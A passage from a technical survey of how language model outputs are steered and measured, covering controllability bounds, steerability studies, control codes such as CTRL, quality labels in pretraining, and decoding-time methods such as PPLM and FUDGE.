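| 0.001 | 180 | 10,260 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 225 | 12,825 | 94% |

The extra confidence requires few additional conversations because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta_R$. The paper's software searches for the combination that needs the fewest conversations. For an overall confidence of 95% on formality, it found 61 starting texts with 204 conversations from each, or 12,444 in total.

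The bounds assume nothing about the model, so they require more samples than most cases need. *GenCtrl* reports a check with a single starting text, using 10,000 replies from Gemma3-4B to approximate the true distribution. The formula required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough.

Finer distinctions require more conversations. Two attributes with ten bins each have up to 100 combinations, which cannot all have a probability above 0.01. With $p$ at 0.01 and $\delta_R$ at 0.001, the bound rises to 1,146 conversations per starting text. Lowering the cut-off $p$ also increases the number required. For a toxicity test with 8 bins, $p = 0.001$ and $\delta_R = 0.05$, the paper's appendix mistakenly gives 2,204 samples, while the formula gives 5,073. With only 2,204, the bound guarantees only that the chance of missing a reachable bin is at most 88%.

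### What it means when a value is missing

Cheng and colleagues' estimate can leave out $\alpha$-controllable values, although they write that it never does. The estimate intersects the reachable sets, which is a stricter test than the definition. A value that 95% of starting texts can reach is $\alpha$-controllable for $\alpha = 0.1$, but it has only a 5% chance of appearing in all 57 reachable sets. In the paper's own illustration, the starting texts are four greetings, and each of four sentence lengths can be reached from exactly three of them. All four lengths are controllable at $\alpha = 0.25$, but intersecting the four reachable sets would remove them all.

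A missing value therefore means that at least one sampled starting text failed to produce it, though the share of all starting texts that would fail could still be a tenth or less.

The estimated controllable set can also be too large. The proof treats each sampled reachable set as if it contained only values above the cut-off $p$, but rarer values can appear too. With a cut-off of 5%, for example, a value produced by 4% of conversations is below the cut-off, but a sample of 180 conversations will almost always include it. The estimated set may therefore contain values that some starting texts produce in only 4% of conversations.

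### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, in conversations of up to five turns with greedy decoding. Another model wrote the starting texts, which were conversation openings unrelated to formality. A neural network trained to rate formality served as the readout. The first request contained only the instruction in one version of the test, and also included five example sentences labelled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formal in the other.

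Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable after five turns, although the controllable set grew from turn to turn. All three tended to produce formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B reached 57%.

Five examples and a single turn gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but narrower coverage for SmolLM3-3B. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether examples or feedback help more in general.

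Full coverage is less impressive because the model is given five labeled examples. In the paper's sample conversations, Qwen3-4B took the example closest to the requested score and changed a few words. If the scorer agreed with the five labels, just copying the nearest example would cover 80% of the range, because each copy counts for every value within 0.1 of its score.

Feedback worked well in some of these conversations but not all. When asked for 25.65% formality, Qwen3-4B first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After feedback, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it first wrote a reply that scored 99.72%, and four rounds of exact feedback brought the score no lower than 99.62%. By the end, the model was only swapping "at once" for "immediately" or "without delay" in the same sentence.

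That miss is within the tolerance of 0.1, so it counts as a success, but Cheng and colleagues found strong overshoots across the experiment, especially from Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with examples. They had expected the scores to settle at the target, since every correction gave the model both the requested and the obtained value. One likely reason the scores did not settle is that the model cannot run the scorer on a draft, so it has to guess how far a change of wording will move the score.

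### Coverage and calibration

Full coverage means that every score can be obtained with some request, but a request for 0.3 may still produce a different score. Calibration is how closely the obtained scores match the requested ones. Cheng and colleagues measured it by the average gap between the two and by how strongly they correlate. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B both had full coverage, but Qwen3-4B followed requests more closely, with a median error of 0.09 across starting texts.

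The distinction matters because users can easily correct for some calibration errors. If a request for 0.3 always produced 0.5 and a request for 0.1 always produced 0.3, a user who wanted 0.3 could learn to ask for 0.1. Users can't make this kind of correction when the result varies unpredictably with the starting text.

Larger models did better, but not by much where calibration was concerned. Cheng and colleagues ran the formality task without examples on five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. Coverage rose up to the largest model. Calibration improved most between the two smallest models and then levelled off, and even the largest had an average error of about 0.25. (The paper gives the length of these conversations as five turns in one place and one turn in another.)

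For comparison, a model that produced random scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, regardless of the request, would have an average error of 1/3. A model that always wrote text with a score of 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25, the same as the 14-billion-weight model. The larger models did respond to the request, since their scores correlated with it, but their average error was no better than that of a model that always scored 0.5.

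Other tasks gave quite different pictures. The table shows coverage after five turns with five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An even or an odd number | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A model can follow requests well and still have low coverage. Calibration was better for string length than for formality. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B usually wrote strings of the requested length whatever the starting text, whereas Gemma3-4B followed formality requests poorly. Yet both models had lower coverage for string length than for formality. SmolLM3-3B chose correctly between even and odd numbers most of the time, but its coverage was zero.

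Much of this is because the intersection is so strict. For string length, the researchers ran ten conversations from each of 61 starting texts, apparently one for each length. If a model failed to produce a seven-character string from even one starting text, seven dropped out of the controllable set. Low coverage can therefore come from a few unlucky starting texts. Average word length was harder in both respects. For long words, Qwen3-4B often fell back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

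The reverse combination, full coverage with almost no calibration, appeared most clearly in image models. Two of them could produce images at every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested and obtained levels was below 0.1. They covered the range because their images varied widely, almost regardless of the request.

### What the guarantees depend on

The guarantees hold only for the chosen requests, readout and starting texts. A user who wants an informal story could ask for a text message between teenagers instead of a story that is "10% formal", and might succeed where the template failed. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some inputs do produce scores near 0 and near 1, so the template partly explains the gaps in coverage. The starting texts were harmless openings, and a system prompt that requires formal language, or a long exchange in slang, could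 change the reachable set.

The readout matters just as much, because a reachable score of 0.3 means only that the scorer rated some text at 0.3. A human reader might rate the same text differently.

Random requests are also a poor model of an adversary. If none of them produces a certain output, the method can show with high confidence that the output is rare among such requests. Someone who searches for an unusual prompt instead of sampling at random, as Bhargava and colleagues did, may still obtain it.

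Finally, the experiments used only small language models. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* pointed out that they left out the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The method would work on those models because it needs only their replies, but the coverage and error figures from small models may not hold for them.

### What a model can produce and what people obtain

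*GenCtrl* replaces the user with a template. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, studied real people, and separated two reasons why they may not get what they want. Let $r$ measure how well an output satisfies a user. The best conceivable output scores $r^*_X$, the best output that the model can produce scores $r^*_S$, and the output that the user actually obtains scores $r_h$. The user's total loss is then

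$$r^*_X - r_h = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r_h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

If the three scores are 10, 9 and 5, the user loses one point to the model's limits and four to the difficulty of steering. A better model in the usual sense would recover at most that one point. A model that always gave the same output would have no steerability gap, but it would be useless to almost everyone.

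Measuring the steerability gap normally requires knowing what users want and what the model could have given them. Vafa and colleagues avoided this requirement by taking an output from a model and asking people to reproduce it with the same model. Because the model has already produced the target, the producibility gap is zero and any shortfall is due to steering.

In the text experiment, five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone. Each participant saw an original headline and its rewritten version, the target, and had five attempts to prompt the model to produce the target. There were 62 participants and 118 target headlines. Other people rated the results and were very satisfied with only about 17% of them. The average rating was almost exactly in the middle of the scale. The last attempt was closer to the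 target than the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance.

The test was harder than ordinary use. Participants could not use words from the target headline unless those words also appeared in the original, because they could otherwise have told the model to repeat the target. Real users can name the words they want and rarely need one exact headline. The study is therefore better evidence that people did not improve with practice than that they fail 83% of the time.

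A larger study of ten image models, with 277 participants and 554 target images, gave similar results. Raters found 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory, and the fifth attempt beat the first 62% of the time. Some of that improvement was luck. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite participants' first prompts without seeing the target or any generated images. When the model made as many rewrites as a participant had attempts, the best result achieved 52% of the human improvement. The best of 20 rewrites achieved 87%.

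Changing the control input helped more than practice did. In a further experiment with 500 people, participants wrote one prompt and then chose repeatedly among variations of the resulting image. When the researchers used reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) to decide how much the variations should differ, the average improvement was more than twice that from rewriting prompts. The image model was the same in both conditions.

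### Tests on larger language models

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested larger models than those in *GenCtrl*, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The models rewrote each of 64 texts toward 32 different goals. A typical instruction was to make the text slightly more formal, much longer and easier to read. The researchers used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and scaled each from 0 to 1. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested and obtained points in this four-dimensional space.

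The median error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen attribute levels. Calibration improved with model size. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 missed the requested change by a median of 67%, and the 70-billion-parameter version by 46%. Some of this error is unavoidable, because "slightly" and "much" don't specify an exact amount of change. Total error fell less with model size, largely because the models also changed attributes that should have stayed the same.

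Chang and colleagues then tested whether the 8-billion-weight model could produce better rewrites by having it write several versions of each text and keeping the one with the smallest error. With four versions, its median error fell to 0.404, below that of a single attempt by any larger model in the study. The small model could therefore produce better texts than it usually did. However, generating more versions soon required much more computation for little gain, since each doubling of their number reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

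In a simpler task with two attributes, reinforcement learning reduced the small model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, while picking the best of 128 versions from the untrained model reduced it only to 0.210. The training rewarded the same scores that the test measured, so part of the gain may be specific to those formulas. But the trained model also handled combinations of requests that were not in its training. It stopped copying the original text unchanged, which the untrained model had done in 13% of cases.

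## Control codes: training a model to obey a label

Chang and colleagues made a small model follow requests more closely by training it further. An older training method labels each training text, for example as "polite" or "horror", so that the model learns what kind of text goes with each label. A user can then ask for that kind of text by supplying the label. The label is a control input, often a single token, and its effect depends on the training texts that had that label.

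### Politeness, subject and length

The English "you" can be translated into German as the informal "du" or the polite "Sie", and the English sentence often doesn't show which is right. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, let the user choose by adding a marker to the end of the English sentence. They trained a model on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles, using a program to label each pair by the pronouns and verb forms in the German. They added the correct marker to about half of the polite and informal sentences, so that the model would also work without one. About half of the neutral sentences got a random marker, to teach the model to ignore it where politeness was irrelevant.

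On 2,000 test sentences that addressed someone as "you", the model produced 1,471 informal translations and 351 polite ones when given no marker. With the polite marker, only 64 were informal, and with the informal marker, only 28 were polite. The exceptions tended to be sentences whose wording strongly suggested how formal the translation should be, such as "You foolish boy", which came out informal even with the polite marker. Such a label makes some outputs more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

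Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016), in *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, used labels for six subject areas, including medicine and news. Adding the label once, at the end of the sentence, improved translations in four areas and worsened them in two. Attaching it to every word improved all six, by 0.26 to 0.92 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The harm from a wrong label was far larger than these gains, with texts about information technology losing 10 to 14 of their 54.6 points.

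A label can also be a number. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (Kikuchi et al., 2016) compared four ways of making a model write headlines of a chosen length. Two left the trained model unchanged and either stopped it at the desired length or discarded drafts outside a permitted range. The other two trained the model to use length as an input. One supplied the desired length once, at the start, and the other supplied the remaining length before each word, after subtracting the length of the words already written. The second design is a simple case of feedback control because each input depends on a measurement of the output so far, although Kikuchi and colleagues did not describe it that way.

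The trained methods tended to give better headlines at 50 and 75 bytes (roughly, characters). At 30 bytes there was no significant difference, perhaps because few training examples were compressed so heavily.

### Several labels at once

Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, trained a model on 2.8 million sentences from film reviews, each with six labels. They turned the labels into a vector and fed it to the model with every word. The table shows where five of the labels came from and how well the model followed them. For the last two, human judges picked the right sentence from a pair, so guessing would have scored 50%.

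| Requested property | Source of the training label | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Personal voice | The sentence contains "I" or "my" | 100% |
| Theme, such as plot or acting | Lists of words | 92% to 99.9% |
| Descriptive | At least 35% adjectives | 86% |
| Positive or negative | The reviewer's score for the film | 86% of pairs |
| Professional or not | The reviewer's status on the website | 72% of pairs |

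The first three figures come from applying the labelling rule to the model's own sentences. They show that the model learned the rule, but not that readers would find the sentences personal or descriptive. Ficler and Goldberg also ran these checks only on the sentences the model gave the highest probability.

To test a combination missing from the training data, they then removed all 75,421 sentences that were both about the plot and in a personal voice, and retrained the model. When they requested that combination, every generated sentence was in a personal voice and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on all the data. The model could therefore combine the two labels without training examples that had both, though less reliably.

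### CTRL

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a general language model. The model had 1.63 billion weights, the most of any publicly released language model at the time, and was trained on 140 GB of text. It used about 50 labels, called control codes. Each code named the source of a text, so nobody had to annotate the data. The codes included "Wikipedia" and "Books", and most of the others stood for Reddit forums. "Horror", for instance, marked stories from r/nosleep.

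An ordinary language model learns the probability of a text $x$. CTRL learns the probability of $x$ given a code $c$, as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c).$$

Ficler and Goldberg had used the same formula. In CTRL, the code is the first token of each training sequence, so the attention layers can use it at every later position. Training raises the probability of each actual next token given the code and the preceding text, so the model learns to use the code wherever it helps predict the next token.

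Given the opening "A knife", CTRL generated praise for a kitchen tool when the code was "Reviews" and a scene with screams and a weeping spider when it was "Horror".

Adding more codes narrows the result. "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 gave an enthusiastic product review, and a rating of 1.0 gave a complaint. After a Reddit code, the user can ask for a title or the body of a post. Training documents from the wider web began with their web address, so an address also works as a code, even if no such page exists. Keskar and colleagues invented an address on CNN's site about a US president meeting a British prime minister. When the address contained the year 2007, the model wrote an article about Bush and Blair. Changing the year to 2014 gave Obama and Cameron, and 2018 gave Trump and May.

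Keskar and colleagues presented sample texts showing that such outputs are reachable, but they did not measure how often the codes worked.

### Running the model backwards

The codes can also be used to ask which source a given text resembles. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each code given the text:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\,p(c')}.$$

Here $p(c)$ is the prior, the probability assigned to the code before looking at the text. Suppose there are only two codes, and the text is "The knife slipped", with one token per word. The model might give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

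| Code | "The" | "knife" | "slipped" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Horror | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00006 |

The text is six times as probable under "Horror". If both codes start out equally likely, the probability of "Horror" is 6/7, or 86%. If the prior instead follows each code's share of the training data, with reviews at 95% and horror stories at 5%, the probability of "Horror" is 0.05 × 6 divided by (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 1), or 24%. Keskar and colleagues found that priors based on the amount of data favoured the large sources too heavily, so they gave every code the same prior.

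Small changes to a text can change its top-ranked source. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions. Without the full stop, it was a forum that explains things in simple terms, presumably because the sentence could then continue in many ways. A text that resembles none of the sources still gets a best match, because the probabilities over the known codes must add up to 1.

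Salesforce's announcement of CTRL, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, described the method as finding the training data that most influenced a generated text. The calculation only finds the code under which the text is most probable. Showing that a source influenced the text would require knowing what the model would have written without that source.

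### Where the word "control" came from

For the term "control codes", Keskar and colleagues cited two studies of bilingual speech, Pfaff's *Constraints on language mixing* (1979) and Poplack's *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL* (1980). The vocabulary did not come from control theory. They wrote that they were inspired by the degree of control available in image generation, and by progress in text generation and in training one model for many tasks.

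Both cited works are about code-switching, the practice of alternating between languages in one conversation or sentence. Poplack studied 20 Puerto Rican speakers in New York and found that even those less fluent in one language could switch between Spanish and English without breaking the grammar of either. In this literature, a code is a language or dialect, not a means of steering a machine. Keskar and colleagues did not explain the citation, but they wrote that their codes let people call up text from "different linguistic communities", which fits the linguists' meaning.

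People already used the word "control" for settings that a user can choose, and the papers on labels from 2016 to 2019 used it in this everyday sense. According to Sennrich and colleagues, researchers had proposed politeness options for rule-based translation in the 1990s, and commercial systems had adopted them by 2004.

### The limits of codes

A user of CTRL can choose only codes that were in its training data. Adding a new attribute means labelling texts for it and training the model again. "Plug and Play Language Models" (PPLM), which introduced a way to steer models without retraining them, pointed out this drawback the same year. CTRL can also follow invented web addresses, which partly gets around the limit, but only because it was trained on many real addresses built from similar parts.

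A code also carries over other features that texts from its source share. Keskar and colleagues saw a harmless example when they combined the code for a diet forum with a request for translation. The output stayed coherent over several lines, which it did not with the translation code alone. They attributed this to the training data, in which the forum examples ran over several lines while the translation examples were single lines in random order.

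A more important side effect is that a control code also brings in other traits of the text it was trained on. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested language models for social bias with 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different professions, sexes, races, religions and political views. CTRL's text leaned strongly one way on measures such as sentiment, toxicity and gender more often with the codes "Opinion" and "Thoughts" than with "Wikipedia". Someone who picks "Opinion" to get an argumentative style therefore also gets other habits of the forum behind that code. Labels that describe the attribute itself, such as a politeness marker, reduce this problem but don't remove it, because polite sentences may also differ from informal ones in subject and vocabulary.

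### Labels for quality

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) later used labels to mark text as good or bad in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A program scored each sentence or line of the training data and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker. They tested this on offensive language, leaked personal information, and Python code that broke the language's style guide. The models were small, with 124 million weights, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

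Korbak and colleagues argued that labelling bad text lets a model learn from it without imitating it, while filtering it out wastes data. They compared labelling with filtering and three other training methods on three problems. They measured how well each model avoided unwanted text and how close its output stayed to GPT-3's, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. No other method beat labelling on both measures for any of the problems. Labelling cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering avoided more of the style errors in code, but made the model's output less similar to GPT-3's than labelling did.

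When every sentence in the training data has a marker, the model also learns to write the markers, so it could produce a "bad" marker halfway through a text and continue accordingly. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of the "bad" marker to zero during generation. The control input was therefore a marker at the start plus a change to the next-token probabilities at every step.

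The method also makes bad text easy to request, because a model trained to produce such text after the "bad" marker should do so for anyone who can insert the marker. Developers therefore have to prevent users from inserting it.

Other researchers added such labels after pretraining. In *Quark* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained a model on texts labelled by measured quality and then requested the highest level. Nvidia's SteerLM (2023) used graded labels for several attributes, such as helpfulness and humour, which a user could set separately for each request. Korbak and colleagues found that models trained with the labels only in a later stage wrote more toxic text than models trained with them from the start.

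### Safety tags and web addresses in pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) trains a model to predict a label rather than obey one. Its developers inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages, at random positions making up 5% of the passage's length, and never into safe ones. Nobody supplies the tag when the model runs. The program keeps several drafts of the reply, checks how probable the tag is as the next token of each, and drops those where the probability is high. A high probability suggests that the draft is turning into the kind of text that carried the tag in training. This is feedback control because the program measures the tag's probability and acts on it while the model writes. The method is limited by the quality of the scoring that decided which training passages were unsafe.

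*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies the point in pretraining at which these tags, and rewritten passages that explain why something is unsafe, first appear. It then measures how often attacks succeed against the models after instruction tuning.

Labels can also make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) returned to CTRL's idea of putting web addresses in front of documents, but used only the site's name. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without the site names needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

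The main difficulty was making the model work without an address. A model that saw addresses throughout training scored only 50.3% when tested without them. Gao and colleagues therefore left addresses out for the last 10% of training, which raised the score to 56.7%. Mixing in 10% of plain documents from the beginning, much as Sennrich and colleagues had left some sentences unmarked, worked nearly as well, at 56.4%. Gao's team ran each experiment only once, so the 0.3-point difference may be due to chance.

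*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation for this dependence, based on experiments with artificial languages whose rules are known. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but did about as well when prompts were longer. Models seem to learn less of this inference when a label already gives them some of the information.

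The addresses still worked as controls. On a common-sense test with no worked examples, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Addresses that they invented for each of the ten tests raised its average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but hardly changed the score of a model trained without addresses.

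Replacing every address with a random string gave the same gain in training efficiency, apparently because the labels only had to show which documents belonged together. Users can't invent useful new labels for steering from random strings, however. They can guess that the name of a made-up quiz site will help only if the model has learned associations with the parts of that name.

### Have instructions replaced codes?

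For users, plain-language instructions have largely replaced control codes. Someone who wants a horror story now asks for one, and a company that wants formal replies writes that in the system prompt. Gao and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that prompting a model with the phrase "according to Wikipedia" can improve its answers, so ordinary words can do part of what CTRL's "Wikipedia" code did.

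Instruction tuning also trains a model on $p(x \mid c)$, but here $c$ is a request in ordinary language and $x$ a good response. Users can combine and reword requests freely, so a new attribute often needs no new training. However, a request such as "slightly more formal" has no exact meaning, whereas a rating of 1.0 in CTRL refers to a particular set of reviews. Chang and colleagues found large errors when they gave GPT-4.1 instructions of that kind. Neither Keskar and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues compared a code with an equivalent instruction in the same model, so their results don't show which gives closer control.

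Developers still use control codes when they need a signal that ordinary text will not contain by accident. Chat models use special markers to separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies, and safety tags work in a similar way. It is less clear whether source labels from pretraining would still steer a finished chatbot, since Gao and colleagues did not study how these labels interact with later stages of training.

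## Changing next-token probabilities during decoding

Control codes work only if a developer has trained the model on labelled text. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and adjust next-token probabilities as the model generates text. A program computes the adjustment at every token, usually with a second, smaller model that recognises the desired attribute. Most of the basic designs date from 2019 to 2021. Researchers have since used nearly the same formulas to make models follow prompts more closely or behave as if they had received extra training.

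### A language model plus an attribute model

A language model gives the probability $p(x)$ of a text $x$. An attribute model, such as a sentiment classifier, gives the probability $p(a \mid x)$ that the text has the attribute $a$. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability of the text among all texts with that attribute:

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(a \mid x).$$

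The denominator is the same for every text, so it only rescales the results to add up to 1. Combining a fixed language model with a separate attribute model therefore gives the probability of a text given an attribute, which CTRL learned in training.

Suppose a model is continuing "The film was" and the attribute is a positive review. With three possible next tokens and invented numbers, the calculation is:

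| Next token | Base probability | Chance of a positive review | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| long | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

"Bad" was twice as likely as "good" and is now a quarter as likely. The products add up to 0.35, which is the chance that the model would have written a positive review without steering. Generating whole reviews and discarding the negative ones would give the same distribution, but would take about three drafts for each positive review. For an attribute that only one text in ten thousand has, it would take about ten thousand drafts, so steering each token is more efficient.

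Steering token by token can be exact. Write $x_{<i}$ for the text before token $i$ and $x_{\le i}$ for the text including it. Then

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) = p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\frac{p(a \mid x_{\le i})}{p(a \mid x_{<i})}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities over a whole text cancels each denominator with the previous token's numerator, leaving $p(x \mid a)$. This works only if $p(a \mid x_{\le i})$ is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute. Several methods instead use a score for the unfinished text as it stands, which is a different quantity.

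Many methods also raise the attribute probability to a power $\omega$, called the strength. With $\omega = 2$, the three tokens get probabilities of 0.03, 0.86 and 0.11. This is no longer Bayes' rule, because it counts the attribute's evidence twice. In practice, the program adds $\omega \log p(a \mid x)$ to each token's logit.

Controllability in the strict sense is trivial for anyone who can set the logits freely. Adding 100 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about $10^{43}$, so a program could force any text one token at a time. But this amounts to writing the text oneself, a loophole similar to the one Bhargava and colleagues closed for prompts. The important questions are how much control a restricted input gives, such as one attribute model with one strength setting, and how it affects the quality of the text.

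### Weighted decoding

The simplest adjustment is a bonus for chosen words. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, used this method, weighted decoding, on a small chatbot. The score of each candidate word $w$ is

$$\log p(w \mid x_{<i}) + \sum_j \lambda_j f_j(w),$$

where each feature $f_j$ measures something about the word and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. To get more questions, they used a feature equal to 1 for question words and the question mark, and 0 for everything else. A weight of 3 would make each of these about 20 times as likely relative to other words.

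The feature scores individual words, however, while whether a reply is a question depends on the whole sentence. A positive weight could produce replies such as "Who? When? How?", and a negative one discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". Another feature rewarded rare words, to make replies less generic. When a user mentioned studying law, a weight of 3 led the chatbot to ask how long they had been studying. A weight of 10 gave a string of words from several languages, and −5 gave only "Oh". The weight at which replies turned into nonsense also varied between examples, so no single weight was safe for all of them.

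Training the chatbot on labelled replies gave a narrower range of word rarity than weighted decoding did, but more sensible text. The labels had almost no effect on how closely a reply related to the user's last message, which weighted decoding controlled well at moderate weights.

### PPLM: changing the logits through the activations

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that changes the logits indirectly by changing the model's activations. At each layer, the attention step computes a key and a value for every token. The key affects how much weight later positions give to that token, and the value is what they receive from it. Models store both to avoid recomputing them. PPLM alters these stored vectors, $H_t$, before the model picks its next token.

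The program first runs the model and has the attribute model estimate how likely the attribute is. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored vectors raises the log-probability of the attribute fastest, and takes a step that way:

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t) \rVert^{\gamma}}.$$

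The change $\Delta H_t$ starts at zero, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the program evens out differences in gradient length. After 3 to 10 steps, the model computes new logits from $H_t + \Delta H_t$. The program then samples a token and repeats the procedure for the next token.

Left unchecked, this soon produces text that satisfies the attribute model but reads as nonsense. PPLM has two safeguards. One adds a penalty to the gradient step for moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the unmodified model (the measure of distance is the KL divergence). The other mixes the modified probabilities $\tilde p$ with the original ones $p$ before sampling:

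$$p_{\text{final}} \propto \tilde p^{\,g}\, p^{\,1-g}, \qquad g \text{ between } 0.8 \text{ and } 0.95.$$

The mixing restrains the modification only mildly. With $g = 0.9$, a token with a modified probability of 0.5 and an original probability of 0.0001 still gets a weight of 0.21 before rescaling.

The attribute models were tiny. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues used the total probability of a list of words as the score. For sentiment, they trained a single layer on film reviews, with about a thousand weights per attribute. The language model was the 345-million-weight version of GPT-2. People judged whether the texts were on topic or had the requested sentiment, and rated their fluency from 1 to 5.

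| Version | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several unsteered drafts | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steps, one draft | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steps, best of several drafts | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the gradient steps. For sentiment, picking the best of several unsteered drafts did about as well as the gradient steps and did not hurt fluency. An unsteered model writes clearly positive or negative text fairly often, so it is easy to find a draft with the right sentiment, but it seldom writes about a given topic by chance.

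In direct comparisons, the full version of PPLM was on topic in 56% of cases and CTRL in 50%, although CTRL had almost five times as many weights. CTRL did better on sentiment, by 76.7% to 70.0%, but the number of judgments reported implies that this comparison covered only 30 pairs of texts, so the difference amounts to two texts. PPLM roughly matched CTRL overall, even though it needed no training of the language model and CTRL had to be trained from scratch.

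PPLM also stayed on topic more often than weighted decoding, in 48% of cases against 36%. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing activations works better than reweighting the output. This may be because a bonus for listed words raises the probability of only those words, while changing activations can also make related words more likely. With the science word list, for example, PPLM's model wrote about a "question" that had puzzled "philosophers" before it used any word on the list. But weighted decoding may have done worse because it scored single words, not because it acted on the logits, and results from a 2021 method support that explanation.

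### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) went back to changing the logits and followed the exact factorisation more closely. Their classifier reads the beginning of a text and predicts whether the whole text will have the attribute. They trained it on labelled texts cut off after each token, giving every partial text the label of the whole. A formal sentence of ten tokens gives ten training examples, all labelled "formal", even if the first token sounds neutral on its own.

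At each step, the program takes the language model's 200 most likely next tokens, appends each to the text so far, and runs the classifier on each result. It multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's probability of the attribute, then rescales the products to sum to 1, as in the film example. To control several attributes at once, the program can add the log-probabilities from separate classifiers, as long as the attributes are roughly independent given the text.

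A difficult test was to complete rhyming couplets. Given the last-but-one line of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the model had to write a line of ten syllables in the right metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. Each condition had its own classifier, all trained on text that GPT-2 had generated. FUDGE met all three conditions in 44% of cases. A version of GPT-2 trained further for the task managed 21%, while PPLM and plain GPT-2 never succeeded. (Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, because the checker rejected old pronunciations and loose rhymes.)

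One line that had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable shows the benefit of looking ahead. After seven syllables, the model could have written "clear", but the rhyme would have come two syllables too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A classifier that scored only the next word would have had no basis for preferring "pretty".

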